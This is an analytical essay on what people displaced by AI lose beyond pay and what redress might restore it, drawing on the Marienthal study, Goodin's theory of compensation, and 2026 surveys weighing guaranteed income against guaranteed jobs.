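# Redress beyond money for people whose work AI displaces

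## What a job gives besides pay, and what can be offered for its loss

Displacement is the loss of a job or an occupation because machines, imports or a closure remove the demand for it. Governments and employers usually respond with money, such as unemployment benefit, severance pay or an early pension, and sometimes add a retraining course. Redress covers anything offered to make good a loss, so besides money it can be a new role, public thanks, credit for past work or a real part in the decision. The prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will displace large numbers of people has renewed the old question of which losses people want made good, in what form, and whether the offer makes them readier to accept the change. Most of the evidence comes from earlier shocks, such as mill closures, the end of coal mining and competition from imports, and whether it applies to AI has to be argued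 case by case.

An invented example helps to fix what is at stake. Denise is 54 and has handled household claims for a regional American insurance company for twenty-two years. The company buys an AI system that reads the photographs, prices the damage and writes to the customer, and it closes her department. She loses:

- her salary, her health insurance and the employer's payments into her pension;
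- a day that starts at half past eight, and a week with a Friday in it;
- eleven colleagues, two of whom she would call friends;
- the knowledge that a family with a burnt kitchen got a fair settlement because she took trouble over it;
- her standing as the person younger handlers went to with the odd cases, and an easy answer when strangers ask what she does;
- a reason to be busy that does not depend on her own willpower;
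- the market for a skill that took her two decades to acquire;
- credit, since the system learned partly from case files that she wrote and nobody has mentioned it;
- any part in the decision, which reached her as an email after it was final.

Severance pay deals with the salary, for a while. The rest of the list is the harder part of the subject.

### Marienthal and Jahoda's list

Several of Denise's losses match those in an account that the social psychologist Marie Jahoda developed from studying unemployment in the 1930s. Marienthal, a village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, lived off one textile factory, which closed in 1929. When a team of researchers began work there about two years later, only one family in five had a member in regular work, and three-quarters depended on unemployment payments. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in German in 1933,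 describes a village that had lost far more than its wages, because the factory had been the centre of its social life. One trained cobbler told the researchers that he had preferred the mill to his own trade because a cobbler sits all day with the same two or three people.

When the people of Marienthal lost their work, they did less of nearly everything, although many political activists of the time expected the unemployed to revolt. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though it had dropped its borrowing charge and recently enlarged its stock. Subscriptions to the main socialist daily fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, despite a special low rate for the unemployed. The local Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the glee club lost 62 per cent, with fees down to almost nothing. The organisations that grew were mostly those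 that offered a financial benefit, such as a cremation society.

Without work, the days lost their structure, and Jahoda and colleagues called the resulting leisure "a tragic gift". Of a hundred men, 88 wore no watch. In his time diary, a man of 33 wrote "in the meantime midday comes around" for the hour from ten to eleven and "empty" for the next. The team also counted, from a concealed window, how often people stopped while walking along the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about one in six women. The women had lost their wages but still had households to run.

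The Marienthal study cannot show how much of this came from having no job and how much from having no money. Household incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and the families in the best spirits had the most to live on. Those whom the researchers classed as unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult equivalent, while those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. The relief rules also discouraged people from being active. A man who took casual work while drawing benefit could lose his payments for a long time, and neighbours reported one another in anonymous letters. Some sixty of the more energetic people had already emigrated. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2023), which evaluates a modern job guarantee in the same place, points out that the original study had no second town for comparison.

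Jahoda developed the general theory much later, in work published in 1981 and 1982, drawing on other studies of unemployment as well as this one. Employment's manifest function, the reason people give for working, is income. It also has five latent functions, which are unintended. It structures the day and the week, brings regular social contact outside the family, ties a person to a collective purpose through the sense of being useful to others, confers status, and enforces activity because other people set the goals. Jahoda held that these functions meet deep psychological needs, and that hobbies or volunteering rarely provide them in sufficient amounts.

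The best summary of the tests since then is *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 106 studies, most of them from Australia, North America and western Europe. It measures the gap between employed and unemployed people in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers usually vary within a group. A gap of 0.2 counts as small and one of 0.8 as large.

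| What work provides | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Weight in predicting mental health, with the other five held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Income (financial situation) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Jahoda was right that unemployed people get less of all five latent functions of work, but she was too optimistic in thinking that the modern welfare state had removed most of the financial hardship of unemployment. In these data, money has the largest weight of any single factor. Money and the five functions together account for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health, a respectable share that still leaves a great deal unexplained. These are also correlations, and depressed people may rate everything lower, or poor health may have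 caused some people to lose their jobs.

Paul and colleagues found that retired people lack the latent functions of work, the benefits a job gives besides pay, nearly as much overall as unemployed people do. Compared with people in work, retired people reported much less social contact (a gap of 1.05) and activity (0.97), but only slightly lower status (0.16). Age and illness must explain part of the loss of contact. Still, the pattern suggests that an accepted reason for not working protects a person's standing but does little to maintain their social contact. If so, a decent early pension might spare displaced workers the embarrassment of saying they have no job, but leave them just as isolated.

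*The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, found that even unskilled manual workers reported more access to the latent functions of work, such as social contact and a structured day, than people without jobs did. So people who did not love their work can also lose these benefits when they lose their jobs.

Unlike Denise's list, Jahoda's leaves out skill, though Paul and colleagues mention competence as a possible sixth latent function. It also leaves out credit and a say, because jobs don't automatically provide them. People can resent lacking both while still employed. Denise feels them as losses because of the way her job ended.

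### Replacing the means or changing the ends

The political philosopher Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, first published in 1989, distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people equivalent means for pursuing the same ends as before, such as an artificial limb for someone who has lost a leg or a sighted assistant for someone who has gone blind. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue some other end, leaving them as well off overall as before. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for the bereaved.

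Standard welfare economics makes no important distinction between restoring what a person lost and giving them something else they like as much. Compensation succeeds if it puts the person back on the same indifference curve, which joins all the bundles of goods they like equally well. The exact point on the curve does not matter, and the cheapest way of getting there is the best. Goodin replies that someone forced to move along the curve is as well off but "differently off". People organise their lives around particular projects, and pushing someone out of one project and into another damages that coherence even if the new project is just as good. It also overrides a choice the person made. Someone who sells your house without your permission cannot defend it by saying that he got an excellent price, or even that you would have accepted the offer if he had reached you.

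The distinction shows up in how people insure themselves. Goodin takes an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent, which implies that she values avoiding the disease at $100,000. Offered insurance on fair terms, she may sensibly buy only enough to cover the medical bills, because the payout would not give her back the breast.

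Money restores a loss in the means-replacing sense when a person can use it to buy another of what they lost. It can replace Denise's salary and buy her new health cover, at a price. Her skill is a doubtful case, because a course can teach her a new one, but the old one keeps its value only if some employer still wants it.

For the other losses, cash mostly works by displacing ends. Denise might use a generous settlement to travel, or to see more of her grandchildren, and she might come out of it happier than before. What she cannot do is buy a place among colleagues who rely on her. Goodin has a useful parallel. Damages paid to a man in a wheelchair do not get him up the steps to the council meetings he used to attend, and a ramp does. Some means exist only if someone provides them in kind, and a job that others need done is one of them. Marienthal offers a hint in the same direction, because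 the books there were free and the loans fell anyway. (The hint is no stronger than that; hungry people have other things on their minds.)

Another job could restore the routine and companionship fairly well, and some sense of use, but not the reputation. Twenty-two years of being the one who knew about subsidence claims is valuable because of its history, much as a keepsake is, and Goodin counts such things as irreplaceable. He recommends trying first to prevent their loss. If the loss happens anyway, people should still get whatever second-best compensation is possible, but nobody may cite the payment as what made the loss acceptable. He recalls that when a commission asked householders near possible sites for a third London airport what price would be just high enough to make them move, eight per cent said that no price would.

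Goodin writes about losses that the state deliberately imposes, and he observes that nobody expects compensation for losses from the ordinary operation of markets. An insurer buying software looks like an ordinary market event, though a government that subsidises AI or sets the rules for its use comes closer to Goodin's case. Whether anyone owes Denise redress is therefore a separate dispute, and its outcome doesn't change what would restore what she lost.

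### A payment with an apology and a payment without one

Two payments of the same amount can mean different things. The philosopher Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, separates the harm in an injury from the wrong in it. If Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, a new bicycle makes up for the loss but doesn't repair the wrong of the theft. A bully who violated someone's rights every week and paid in full each time would only be paying a price for doing so. In her view, apologetic compensation, an offer of money, goods or services that itself expresses regret, could repair the wrong. Non-apologetic compensation covers the loss without expressing regret. Other philosophers think payment can never repair a wrong without a separate apology, but Hayenhjelm thinks payment with the right meaning is enough.

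If the insurer only bought a better tool, it harmed Denise without wronging her, and an apology would be odd or merely polite. An argument that it wronged her would have to rest on narrower facts, such as using her files without asking or making the decision without saying anything to her staff. And if the company plans to do the same to the next department in the spring, its regret will look much like the bully's.

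Acknowledgement is possible without guilt, though. Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, considers islanders who will lose their homeland to rising seas, and argues that money alone can belittle them because it treats the homeland as worth its market price. He proposes public acknowledgement and apology in addition to compensation, since the islanders will still need somewhere to live. Losing a job is a smaller loss than losing a country, but material needs still come first, so giving Denise a plaque without severance pay would be an insult.

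### Six things to offer

The proposals for people whose work AI displaces come down to six, and each has defenders with a serious case.

Defenders of cash, the default remedy, argue that people know what they need. Denise may want to retire, retrain, nurse her mother or start a business, and no official can tell which of these would give her life a point. If the state tries to provide meaning along with the money, they argue, it is deciding how adults should live. They can also use Goodin's own appeal to autonomy, since unconditional cash leaves the choice of ends to the person who has to live with it. A guaranteed income, meaning a regular payment with no duty to work, also lets people refuse a bad job or leave a bad marriage. It would have removed the rule that made Marienthal's unemployed afraid to take a day's work.

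Supporters of offering a new role argue from the latent functions of work. If work supplies structure, company and purpose, the nearest substitute for a job is another job. The state can provide one through a job guarantee, which is a publicly funded post for anyone who wants work and cannot find it. Jahoda went back to Marienthal late in 1933 and concluded that only work of some kind could counter the resignation she had seen, though she detested the regime that was then running the work scheme. Modern supporters insist on a voluntary post with a proper wage. Kasy and Lehner list the dangers of a job guarantee, among them forced work and meaningless tasks.

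Recognition covers thanks, honours, ceremonies and apologies. Its advocates think that much of the pain of displacement is a loss of standing, the suspicion that one's working life was just a cost to be cut. Any community can afford to say publicly that the work mattered, which is hard to convey with cash.

Credit is a narrower form of redress and more specific to AI. An AI model learns from the recorded work of people who may later compete with it, whereas a loom did not learn from the weaver's cloth. Public credit would make those people's contribution visible. For Denise, it would mean that the company says whose files trained its system. Her claim to credit rests on authorship, so it would hold even if she were neither poor nor unemployed.

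The case for giving workers a say starts from the claim that fair compensation cannot replace consent. Hayenhjelm gives the example of a voter who has so far read only one candidate's programme and likes it. Nobody may cast her vote for her because of that preference, since she decides when she knows enough to choose. Similarly, an employer cannot work out from a survey what its staff would have agreed to. Unions, works councils and seats on the board let workers bargain over the timing and terms of the change, and over whether it should happen. They may also know things about the work that managers do not.

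The last offer is to preserve the old job, through tariffs in the case of trade or through limits on automation. This follows from Goodin's advice that prevention beats compensation where the thing at risk is irreplaceable. It is the only offer on the list that would let Denise keep her colleagues, her routine and her reputation together. Other people pay for it, in her case through higher insurance premiums, and its supporters answer that they would rather pay those than see towns ruined.

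A negotiated closure might combine several forms of redress, such as severance, a place in another department and a public thank-you, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

### How much displacement AI has caused so far

By late 2026 the shock was much more expected than observed, at least in the United States, where most of the figures come from. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the November total at 75,321, up from 43,994 in October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 per cent, according to a Chinese financial news summary of the firm's figures (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That was more than sixteen times the October number. It brought the cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for January to November, and to 214,218 since the firm began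 tracking them separately in 2023.

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) lists consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, among the companies that cited AI for job cuts in November. Yet announced cuts of all kinds were 41 per cent lower over the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Employers also choose the reasons they give in these announcements, and automation sounds better to shareholders than falling sales. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) had already compared such explanations with labour data that did not support them.

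Workers expect far more job loss from AI than has been measured so far. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent. Those who used it at work put the chance at 25 per cent, and each extra ten hours of weekly use was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The researchers also compared more and less exposed occupations as the technology spread, and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs. Their estimates leaned towards harm but were precise enough to rule out anything like mass displacement. Other economists cited in the paper have found losses concentrated among young and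 entry-level workers.

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon instead asked about the past, in a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed American adults in July and August 2026. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), he reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent reported a promotion connected with it. Because the survey included only people with jobs, it left out anyone who, like Denise, was still looking for work.

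## Surveys that put a price on work

Economists often value things that have no market price by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Julian Jacobs (2026) did this with jobs in *What is Work For?* The polling organisation More in Common put his questions to 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, about 2,000 each in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Those in work said what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey. He concludes that paying an income to displaced workers may be necessary but is unlikely to be enough, because most people get more from their jobs than money. His figures support the claim that people get more than money from work, but it is much less clear that they show cash would fall short, partly because of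 the formula he uses.

### The formula

The reservation transfer is the smallest guaranteed income for which a person would willingly leave their job. Jacobs derives it by comparing two situations. In one, the person earns a salary M and gets non-monetary value W from working. In the other, the person has no job, receives a transfer T from the state, and gets non-monetary value N from whatever they do instead. The letter a stands for what one more unit of income is worth to them.

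Value of working = a × M + W

Value of not working = a × T + N

The person has no preference between the two lives when these are equal. Subtracting N from both sides and dividing by a gives the reservation transfer:

T = M + (W − N) / a

For example, a woman might earn $60,000 a year, roughly the median full-time salary in the United States. If the purpose, company and standing she gets from her job were worth $15,000 a year to her, and what she would get without it were worth $9,000, she would need the $6,000 difference on top of her salary to leave. That comes to $66,000 a year, or 110 per cent of her salary. If the two values were swapped, she would leave for $54,000. If both were $15,000, she would ask for $60,000, however much she loved the job, because the formula depends only on the difference.

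If AI takes the first woman's job and the state pays her 60 per cent of her salary, or $36,000 a year, she is worse off by the equivalent of $30,000 a year. Of that, $24,000 is lost income and $6,000 is everything else she loses with the job. If the state paid her full salary, she would still be worse off by the equivalent of $6,000 a year. Jacobs argues that many displaced workers would be in this position.

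The price people name also depends on how much money they have, because an extra dollar usually means more to people who have fewer of them. If $1,000 is worth two units to a poorer worker, the same 6-unit gap comes to only $3,000. Two people who lose equally good jobs can therefore name different prices, and a low price may only mean that someone needs the money.

Jacobs divides the gap between W and N into purpose, community and status, and leaves other things, such as the daily routine in Jahoda's list, to an error term. He does not account for free time. He expects a worker who cares only about pay to ask for roughly her full salary, but she would also get her weekdays back, and most people would give up some income for that. In the survey, the workers who put pay first did settle for much less than their salary.

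### Sorting workers by what they value

To find out which losses matter to whom, Jacobs asked people to rate nine features of a working life from "very important" to "not important at all". He used eight of them, in four groups:

- pay, meaning salary and benefits such as a pension or health care;
- purpose, meaning fulfilment, learning and making a contribution to society;
- community, meaning a sense of belonging and the chance to meet people;
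- status, which rested on a single item about social status or recognition.

He dropped the ninth feature, "having time and space to be myself", because it concerns time away from work, though the other side of the formula requires exactly that.

Each worker's highest average score decided their profile. Of the 6,224 people with a profile, 33 per cent were purpose-driven, 26 per cent pay-driven, 23 per cent community-driven and 17 per cent status-driven. The pay-driven share ran from 15 per cent in India and 19 per cent in Denmark to 32 per cent in the UK and 38 per cent in the US. Income made almost no difference to the purpose-driven share, which was 32 per cent in low-income households and 34 per cent in high-income ones. It was 33 per cent among craft workers and 38 per cent among professionals. These figures are evidence against the idea that only people with interesting careers care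 about more than the wage, and they fit the earlier German finding on unskilled manual workers.

The finding that nearly three-quarters of workers value something else above pay is weaker than it looks, because 2,000 of the 6,224 had two or more motives tied for first place. Jacobs broke each tie in favour of whichever motive fewer workers rated that highly. Pay was the most common motive at the top score, so it lost every tie at that score. Someone who marked salary, benefits and all three purpose items "very important" was classed as purpose-driven. If every tie involved pay, the share who put pay first or joint first could be as high as 58 per cent. The rule matters less for comparisons between profiles, because it puts people who also care a lot about pay into the other three, which should shrink the differences between those profiles and the pay-driven one. When Jacobs used the raw scores,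 without profiles or ties, purpose still went with a higher price and status with a lower one.

If Denise, the invented claims handler, had rated her salary, her colleagues, her usefulness and her reputation all as very important, she would have no profile, because Jacobs left out the 771 workers who scored the four groups equally. He also warns that a worker's job may shape their profile. People in dull or insecure work may put pay first because pay is all they get from it.

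### The offers and the answers

The survey then offered workers a guaranteed income of 60 per cent of their current salary if they quit, with health care, pension and paid leave kept. Each time a worker refused, the offer rose by ten percentage points, up to 120 per cent.

A slight majority of the 7,106 workers surveyed would leave their jobs for 80 per cent of their salary. About 65 per cent would leave for 90 per cent of salary, and about 75 per cent for full salary. One in five refused even 120 per cent. Among those who accepted some offer, the median price was 70 per cent of salary, or $42,000 for someone earning $60,000.

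| Profile | Median price among those who accepted an offer | Median price counting those who refused every offer | Refused 120 per cent of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-driven | 80% | 90% | 23% |
| Community-driven | 70% | 80% | 17% |
| Pay-driven | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Status-driven | 60% | 70% | 17% |

Some of the workers who refused every offer surely do have work that money cannot replace, but others may have refused for different reasons. Even among pay-driven workers, one in seven turned down 120 per cent of their pay, perhaps because they doubted that the payments would last. Of the 882 workers with no profile, most of whom had given all four groups the same score, about a third (286) refused everything. Some of them may treasure every part of their job, and others may simply have clicked the same answer all the way down both lists. Among the 1,128 respondents outside the workforce,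 22 per cent also turned down every offer, though they had no job to protect. The true share of workers who would not give up their work for any sum is therefore probably below a fifth.

India also raises the share, as 29 per cent of workers there refused 120 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the UK and 18 per cent in both the US and Denmark. Because the Indian survey ran online, it reached a young and privileged part of the workforce, 77 per cent of them graduates and 84 per cent in white-collar jobs, so its results don't represent Indian workers in general. The pattern by profile holds without India. In the other three countries, 20.5 per cent of purpose-driven workers refused every offer, compared with 12.8 per cent of pay-driven workers.

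People may also refuse because they expect promotion, which would make an income fixed to today's salary a poor deal. Jacobs tested this explanation and found that the youngest workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least. Among people who accepted an offer, those aged 18 to 29 wanted 73 per cent of their salary on average, and those aged 55 and over wanted 78 per cent.

After adjusting for income, occupation, age, sex, education, part-time work and country, Jacobs estimates that purpose-driven workers want 1.85 percentage points of salary more than pay-driven workers, or $1,110 a year on $60,000. This estimate excludes the most attached workers, those who refused every offer. Assuming they would have accepted 120 per cent of their salary raises the premium to 4.58 points ($2,748). A Tobit model, which treats their price as unknown but above 120 per cent, gives 5.77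 points ($3,462). Assuming they would all hold out for double their salary gives 10.36 points ($6,216).

Each of these sums is only a comparison with people who put pay first, who themselves accept less than their salary, so none of them is the value of purpose at work. In the Tobit model the average price is 90 per cent of salary for purpose-driven workers and 85 per cent for pay-driven ones. On a $60,000 salary that is about $54,200 against $50,700, so even the average purpose-driven worker would accept a loss of income to leave. The purpose-driven average exceeds 100 per cent only under the assumption about doubled salaries. Profiles also predict an individual's price poorly. In the model that gives the premium of $1,110, the profile, the worker's fear of AI and all the other characteristics together account for only 5 per cent of the variation in price.

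Jacobs had predicted that workers with any non-monetary attachment to work would ask for more than pay-driven workers, but status-driven workers asked for less. He attributes this to their seeing a guaranteed income as something to fall back on while they look for a better position or start a business. They were the most confident of finding a comparable job, and 55 per cent planned to continue some kind of paid work. He concedes that this explains only part of the result, because after adjustment purpose-driven and community-driven workers were almost as likely to plan to continue paid work.

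Two features of the method make the result less certain. When refusers are counted, the gap of about 2 points between the status-driven and the pay-driven shrinks to around 1.3 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The other feature, a first offer of 60 per cent, works in the opposite direction. The median price among status-driven workers who accepted an offer was also 60 per cent, so at least half of them took the first offer, and they might have taken 40. Jacobs corrects carefully for the 120 per cent ceiling but makes no comparable correction for the floor, so his averages are too high for every group and most of all for this one. The floor also matters for policy, because a flat payment of $1,000 a month would replace 20 per cent of a $60,000 salary, and the survey offered nobody a rate that low.

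### Would cash be enough?

In the formula, the three-quarters of these workers who would leave for full salary or less get at least as much non-monetary value from life outside the job as from the job. For the slight majority who would leave at 80 per cent, life outside is worth at least a fifth of their salary more than life in the job, or $12,000 a year to someone on $60,000. Taken at face value, these answers imply that a full replacement income would leave most people no worse off by their own estimate, and that the loss cash cannot cover would fall on the remaining quarter. Jacobs's conclusion is much less favourable to cash.

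People who would leave a job may still want to work. In answer to a separate question about what they would do if they lost their job and had a basic income, 79 per cent of pay-driven workers chose rest, hobbies or travel, but people could choose more than one answer, and 39 per cent also wanted paid work or a business. Among the purpose-driven, 57 per cent would volunteer or care for someone, as would 51 per cent of the community-driven, and 46 per cent of each group would look for paid work or start a business. *Guaranteed basic income from the perspective of self‐determination theory* cites a 2017 report in which 53 per cent of Europeans thought that others would quit work entirely if they had a basic income, but only 3 per cent said that they themselves would quit without looking for another job. In a small global survey reported by TIME (2026), 52 per cent preferred a world with guaranteed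 jobs and 39 per cent one with guaranteed income.

This reply succeeds, but it only partly helps the case for redress beyond money. It implies that many people would use cash to get back into work, so cash might do quite well as long as there are jobs to return to. The survey's prices come from a labour market in which other jobs still exist. If AI removed many occupations at once, N would fall for anyone who had been counting on another job, and the reservation transfer would rise by an unknown amount. Some people might find company more easily with more neighbours at home during the day, but in Marienthal the clubs emptied, though poverty may also have been to blame.

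Being pushed out is also different from choosing to go. The worker who accepts 80 per cent in the survey has weighed the offer and kept her benefits, and she can tell people that she left. Denise had no such choice and was notified by email. As in Goodin's example of the house sold without its owner's permission, a price someone would have accepted doesn't settle whether anyone may impose it. The price also leaves out any loss of standing from being pushed out and any anger at having had no say, and Jacobs did not ask about either.

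The people AI displaces are also not necessarily those who would give up work for a small payment. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, argue that if machines make labour worth less, society should phase out work first for people with low productivity and low job satisfaction. There is no reason to expect AI to displace people in that order. In the Jacobs survey, 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, against 29 per cent of manual and service workers. White-collar workers were also slightly more likely to refuse every offer (21 per cent against 17). A voluntary scheme would mostly attract people who are willing to leave, but closing a department also displaces people who are not, and a payment at the average price is too low for them.

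People may also misjudge how they would feel without work. Community-driven workers asked for no more money than pay-driven workers, and Jacobs suggests that they expect to spend the extra time on family, friends and local life. Paul and colleagues found a lack of company among retired people, which gives some reason to doubt that this would work out. If community-driven workers are too optimistic about replacing the company they had at work, the prices they gave are too low.

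Nobody in the survey left a job, and Jacobs worries that people overstate their attachment when nothing is at stake. Respondents who noticed that each refusal brought a better offer also had a reason to keep refusing. Both errors would make the prices too high, while bad forecasting and the omitted harm of being pushed out would make them too low. Only a real offer would show which matters more. For now, the survey is decent evidence that a secure and generous income would satisfy more people than the talk of lost meaning suggests, and that a minority, larger among the purpose-driven, would still want something else.

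### Identity, control and dignity

People may also want back a say over what happens to them, which Jacobs leaves out. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed American adults about both control and meaning in *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, published on 13 October 2026. Among those with jobs, 81 per cent called paid work extremely or very important to their role in their family, 70 per cent to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64 per cent to their personal identity. Half were highly confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, but only 40 per cent were highly confident that they could control their career path. Among all adults, 52 per cent agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

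Three-quarters of workers were ready to quit if still paid their salary, despite those ratings of importance, partly because a person can call work very important to her identity without ranking it above anything else. In March 2026, Verasight's *Jobs are more livelihood than identity* (2026) made 1,000 American adults choose between the two, and 40 per cent said that their job was just what they did for a living, while 30 per cent said that it gave them a sense of identity. Most of the rest were not working. Among those in work, the shares were roughly 54 and 41 per cent. An offer that secures their living will therefore appeal strongly to the larger group.

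On dignity, 65 per cent of adults in the Elon survey agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. The statement is easy to agree with because it already assumes the loss of meaning. The centre's earlier poll, from May 2026, is better evidence. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 64 per cent of American adults chose the statement that AI will undermine purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, while 36 per cent chose the opposite statement, that it will free people to find more of both. These are predictions about society, though, whereas the workers who answered Jacobs were talking about their own lives. People in his British and American samples also thought that AI would be worse for society than for themselves.

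The Imagining the Digital Future Center also found that only 11 per cent of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs, while 58 per cent had little or no confidence. Sixty per cent of adults agreed that workers must adapt by themselves and not expect outside help, but 59 per cent also agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared.

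That distrust affects the prices, because every offer in the Jacobs survey was guaranteed. Take a worker on $60,000 who would leave for a certain $48,000. If she believes there is only a three-in-four chance that the payments will continue, and has nothing else to fall back on, she needs $64,000, since three-quarters of $64,000 is $48,000. Her price is now above her salary, though she likes the job no more than before. Her job is uncertain too, which would lower her price by the same arithmetic. Jacobs found that workers who thought AI more likely to replace them asked for less in all four profiles, by about two to four points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. He cannot tell whether fear lowers the price or whether gloomier people both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less. If fear does lower it, a government that set its payments by asking workers when they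 were close to losing their jobs would pay too little, because their answers would understate how much they value those jobs.

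## Surveys that make people choose between a job, an income and protection

The workers in the Jacobs survey chose between the job they had and an income without it. But once a job has gone, a government can offer the person a new job or an income, or try to protect the jobs that remain. In almost every survey that compares these options, guaranteed jobs are more popular than cash, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the question describes each one.

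### Unemployed Austrians

In *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, Lehner (2026) presented two schemes to 1,215 unemployed people in Austria by telephone between May and July 2021. One was a job guarantee, under which anyone out of work for more than a year could choose to take non-profit work in their own municipality or district. The other was a basic income for everyone living in Austria, whatever they earned or owned. Lehner randomly assigned each person one of three monthly after-tax amounts and used it for both schemes. The amounts were €1,000, about the average unemployment benefit; €1,500, a low wage; and €2,000, the wage of someone a third of the way up the wage scale.

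| Monthly amount | Support the guaranteed job | Support the guaranteed income | Support both | Support neither | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 60% | 8% | 69% |
| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 70% | 8% | 84% |

On average, 84 per cent supported the job guarantee and 62 per cent the income. Most people supported both (718 of 1,215), while 298 supported only the job guarantee and 37 only the income.

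The 22 points look like a measure of how much people value work over and above money, but the two schemes differed in too many other ways. Lehner's interviewers told people that the basic income would replace all existing social benefits, and they attached no such condition to the job. The people interviewed had about €910 a month in benefits of all kinds. A basic income of €1,000 would have left the average person €90 better off, and anyone on a higher benefit worse off. Supporting the job guarantee put nothing at risk, since a person could turn the job down and keep the benefit. So a respondent who cared only about money, and had no wish to work, still had a good reason to prefer the job guarantee. (Some things pull the other way. The basic income would have continued after the person found work, and the rest of the household would have received it too.)

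Neither question mentioned cost. Paying €2,000 a month to each of Austria's roughly nine million residents would cost about €216 billion a year, around half of annual output at the time. Respondents who doubted the state could sustain that might have preferred the job guarantee even if they didn't care about work. Others may dislike paying the rich, or paying people who give nothing in return. Lehner accepts that the survey can only compare the two packages as wholes. A cleaner test would offer an income to the same people who qualify for the job and leave their other benefits unchanged.

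The last column of the table is a better guide to how much people value work. At €1,000 a month, a third of these unemployed people said they would take the job, although it paid the average person only about €90 more than staying at home. Some of them were on much lower benefits, so a third probably overstates the share who would work mainly for the sake of working. The share doubled when the pay rose to €1,500, so about another third wanted the job only if it paid clearly more than the benefit. Nearly half of those who supported the scheme at the lowest wage would not have taken the job themselves. These are all statements of intent, and trials in which people actually receive the job or the cash are a stricter test.

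Lehner's respondents differ from the people AI is expected to displace. The two strongest predictors of turning the job down were a high benefit and a prestigious last occupation. Among people offered the two higher amounts, the 61 who opposed both schemes had held better-regarded jobs than the rest and drew about €1,050 a month in benefits, compared with about €900. Denise is more like these opponents than the typical supporter, and she might see a post with the local council's gardening project as another loss of standing. The unemployed also tend to favour such schemes more than the public does. In a 2016 European survey, 46 per cent of Austrians supported a basic income, while support among the unemployed was close to Lehner's 62 per cent.

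### Polls about AI

Two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, ran the global poll in TIME. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the two futures that people chose between. In the United States, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. They too preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, which first published the results. In its next poll, reported in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked what the government should do first for people who lose their jobs to AI.

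| Survey | Who answered | The job | The income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehner | 1,215 unemployed Austrians, by telephone, 2021 | Voluntary community work, with the benefit system unchanged | A payment to everyone that replaces all benefits | 84% and 62%, rated separately |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,041 people in 64 countries, online, 2026 | A society of guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and better conditions | A society in which work is no longer central | 52% to 39% |
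| Blue Rose Research | 6,594 Americans, online, March 2026 | New "good-paying jobs" | Money to "meet their basic needs" | 54% to 17% |

The widest gap comes from the question that set a good wage against bare subsistence, where most people would prefer the wage whether or not they found work meaningful. The global poll also offered respondents a better job than most of them had. Only 27 per cent said that their current job met their own definition of a good one, though 67 per cent said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. Struggling households also preferred jobs, except that people who disliked their current job split about evenly.

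The Collective Intelligence Project recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and does not present the poll as representative of any country. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents were under 35. In North America, jobs led by 47 to 41 per cent, which is close to a tie in a small subsample.

Participants in the global poll also voted on one another's reasons. Around 60 per cent agreed that work gives people purpose and company, and a similar share agreed that an income would let people do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Participants were much more divided over whether free money makes people idle and violent. In Western Asia, 74 per cent agreed with one answer along those lines, compared with 10 per cent of Buddhists. Some people therefore support a job guarantee because they want work for themselves, and others because they want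 other people to have to work.

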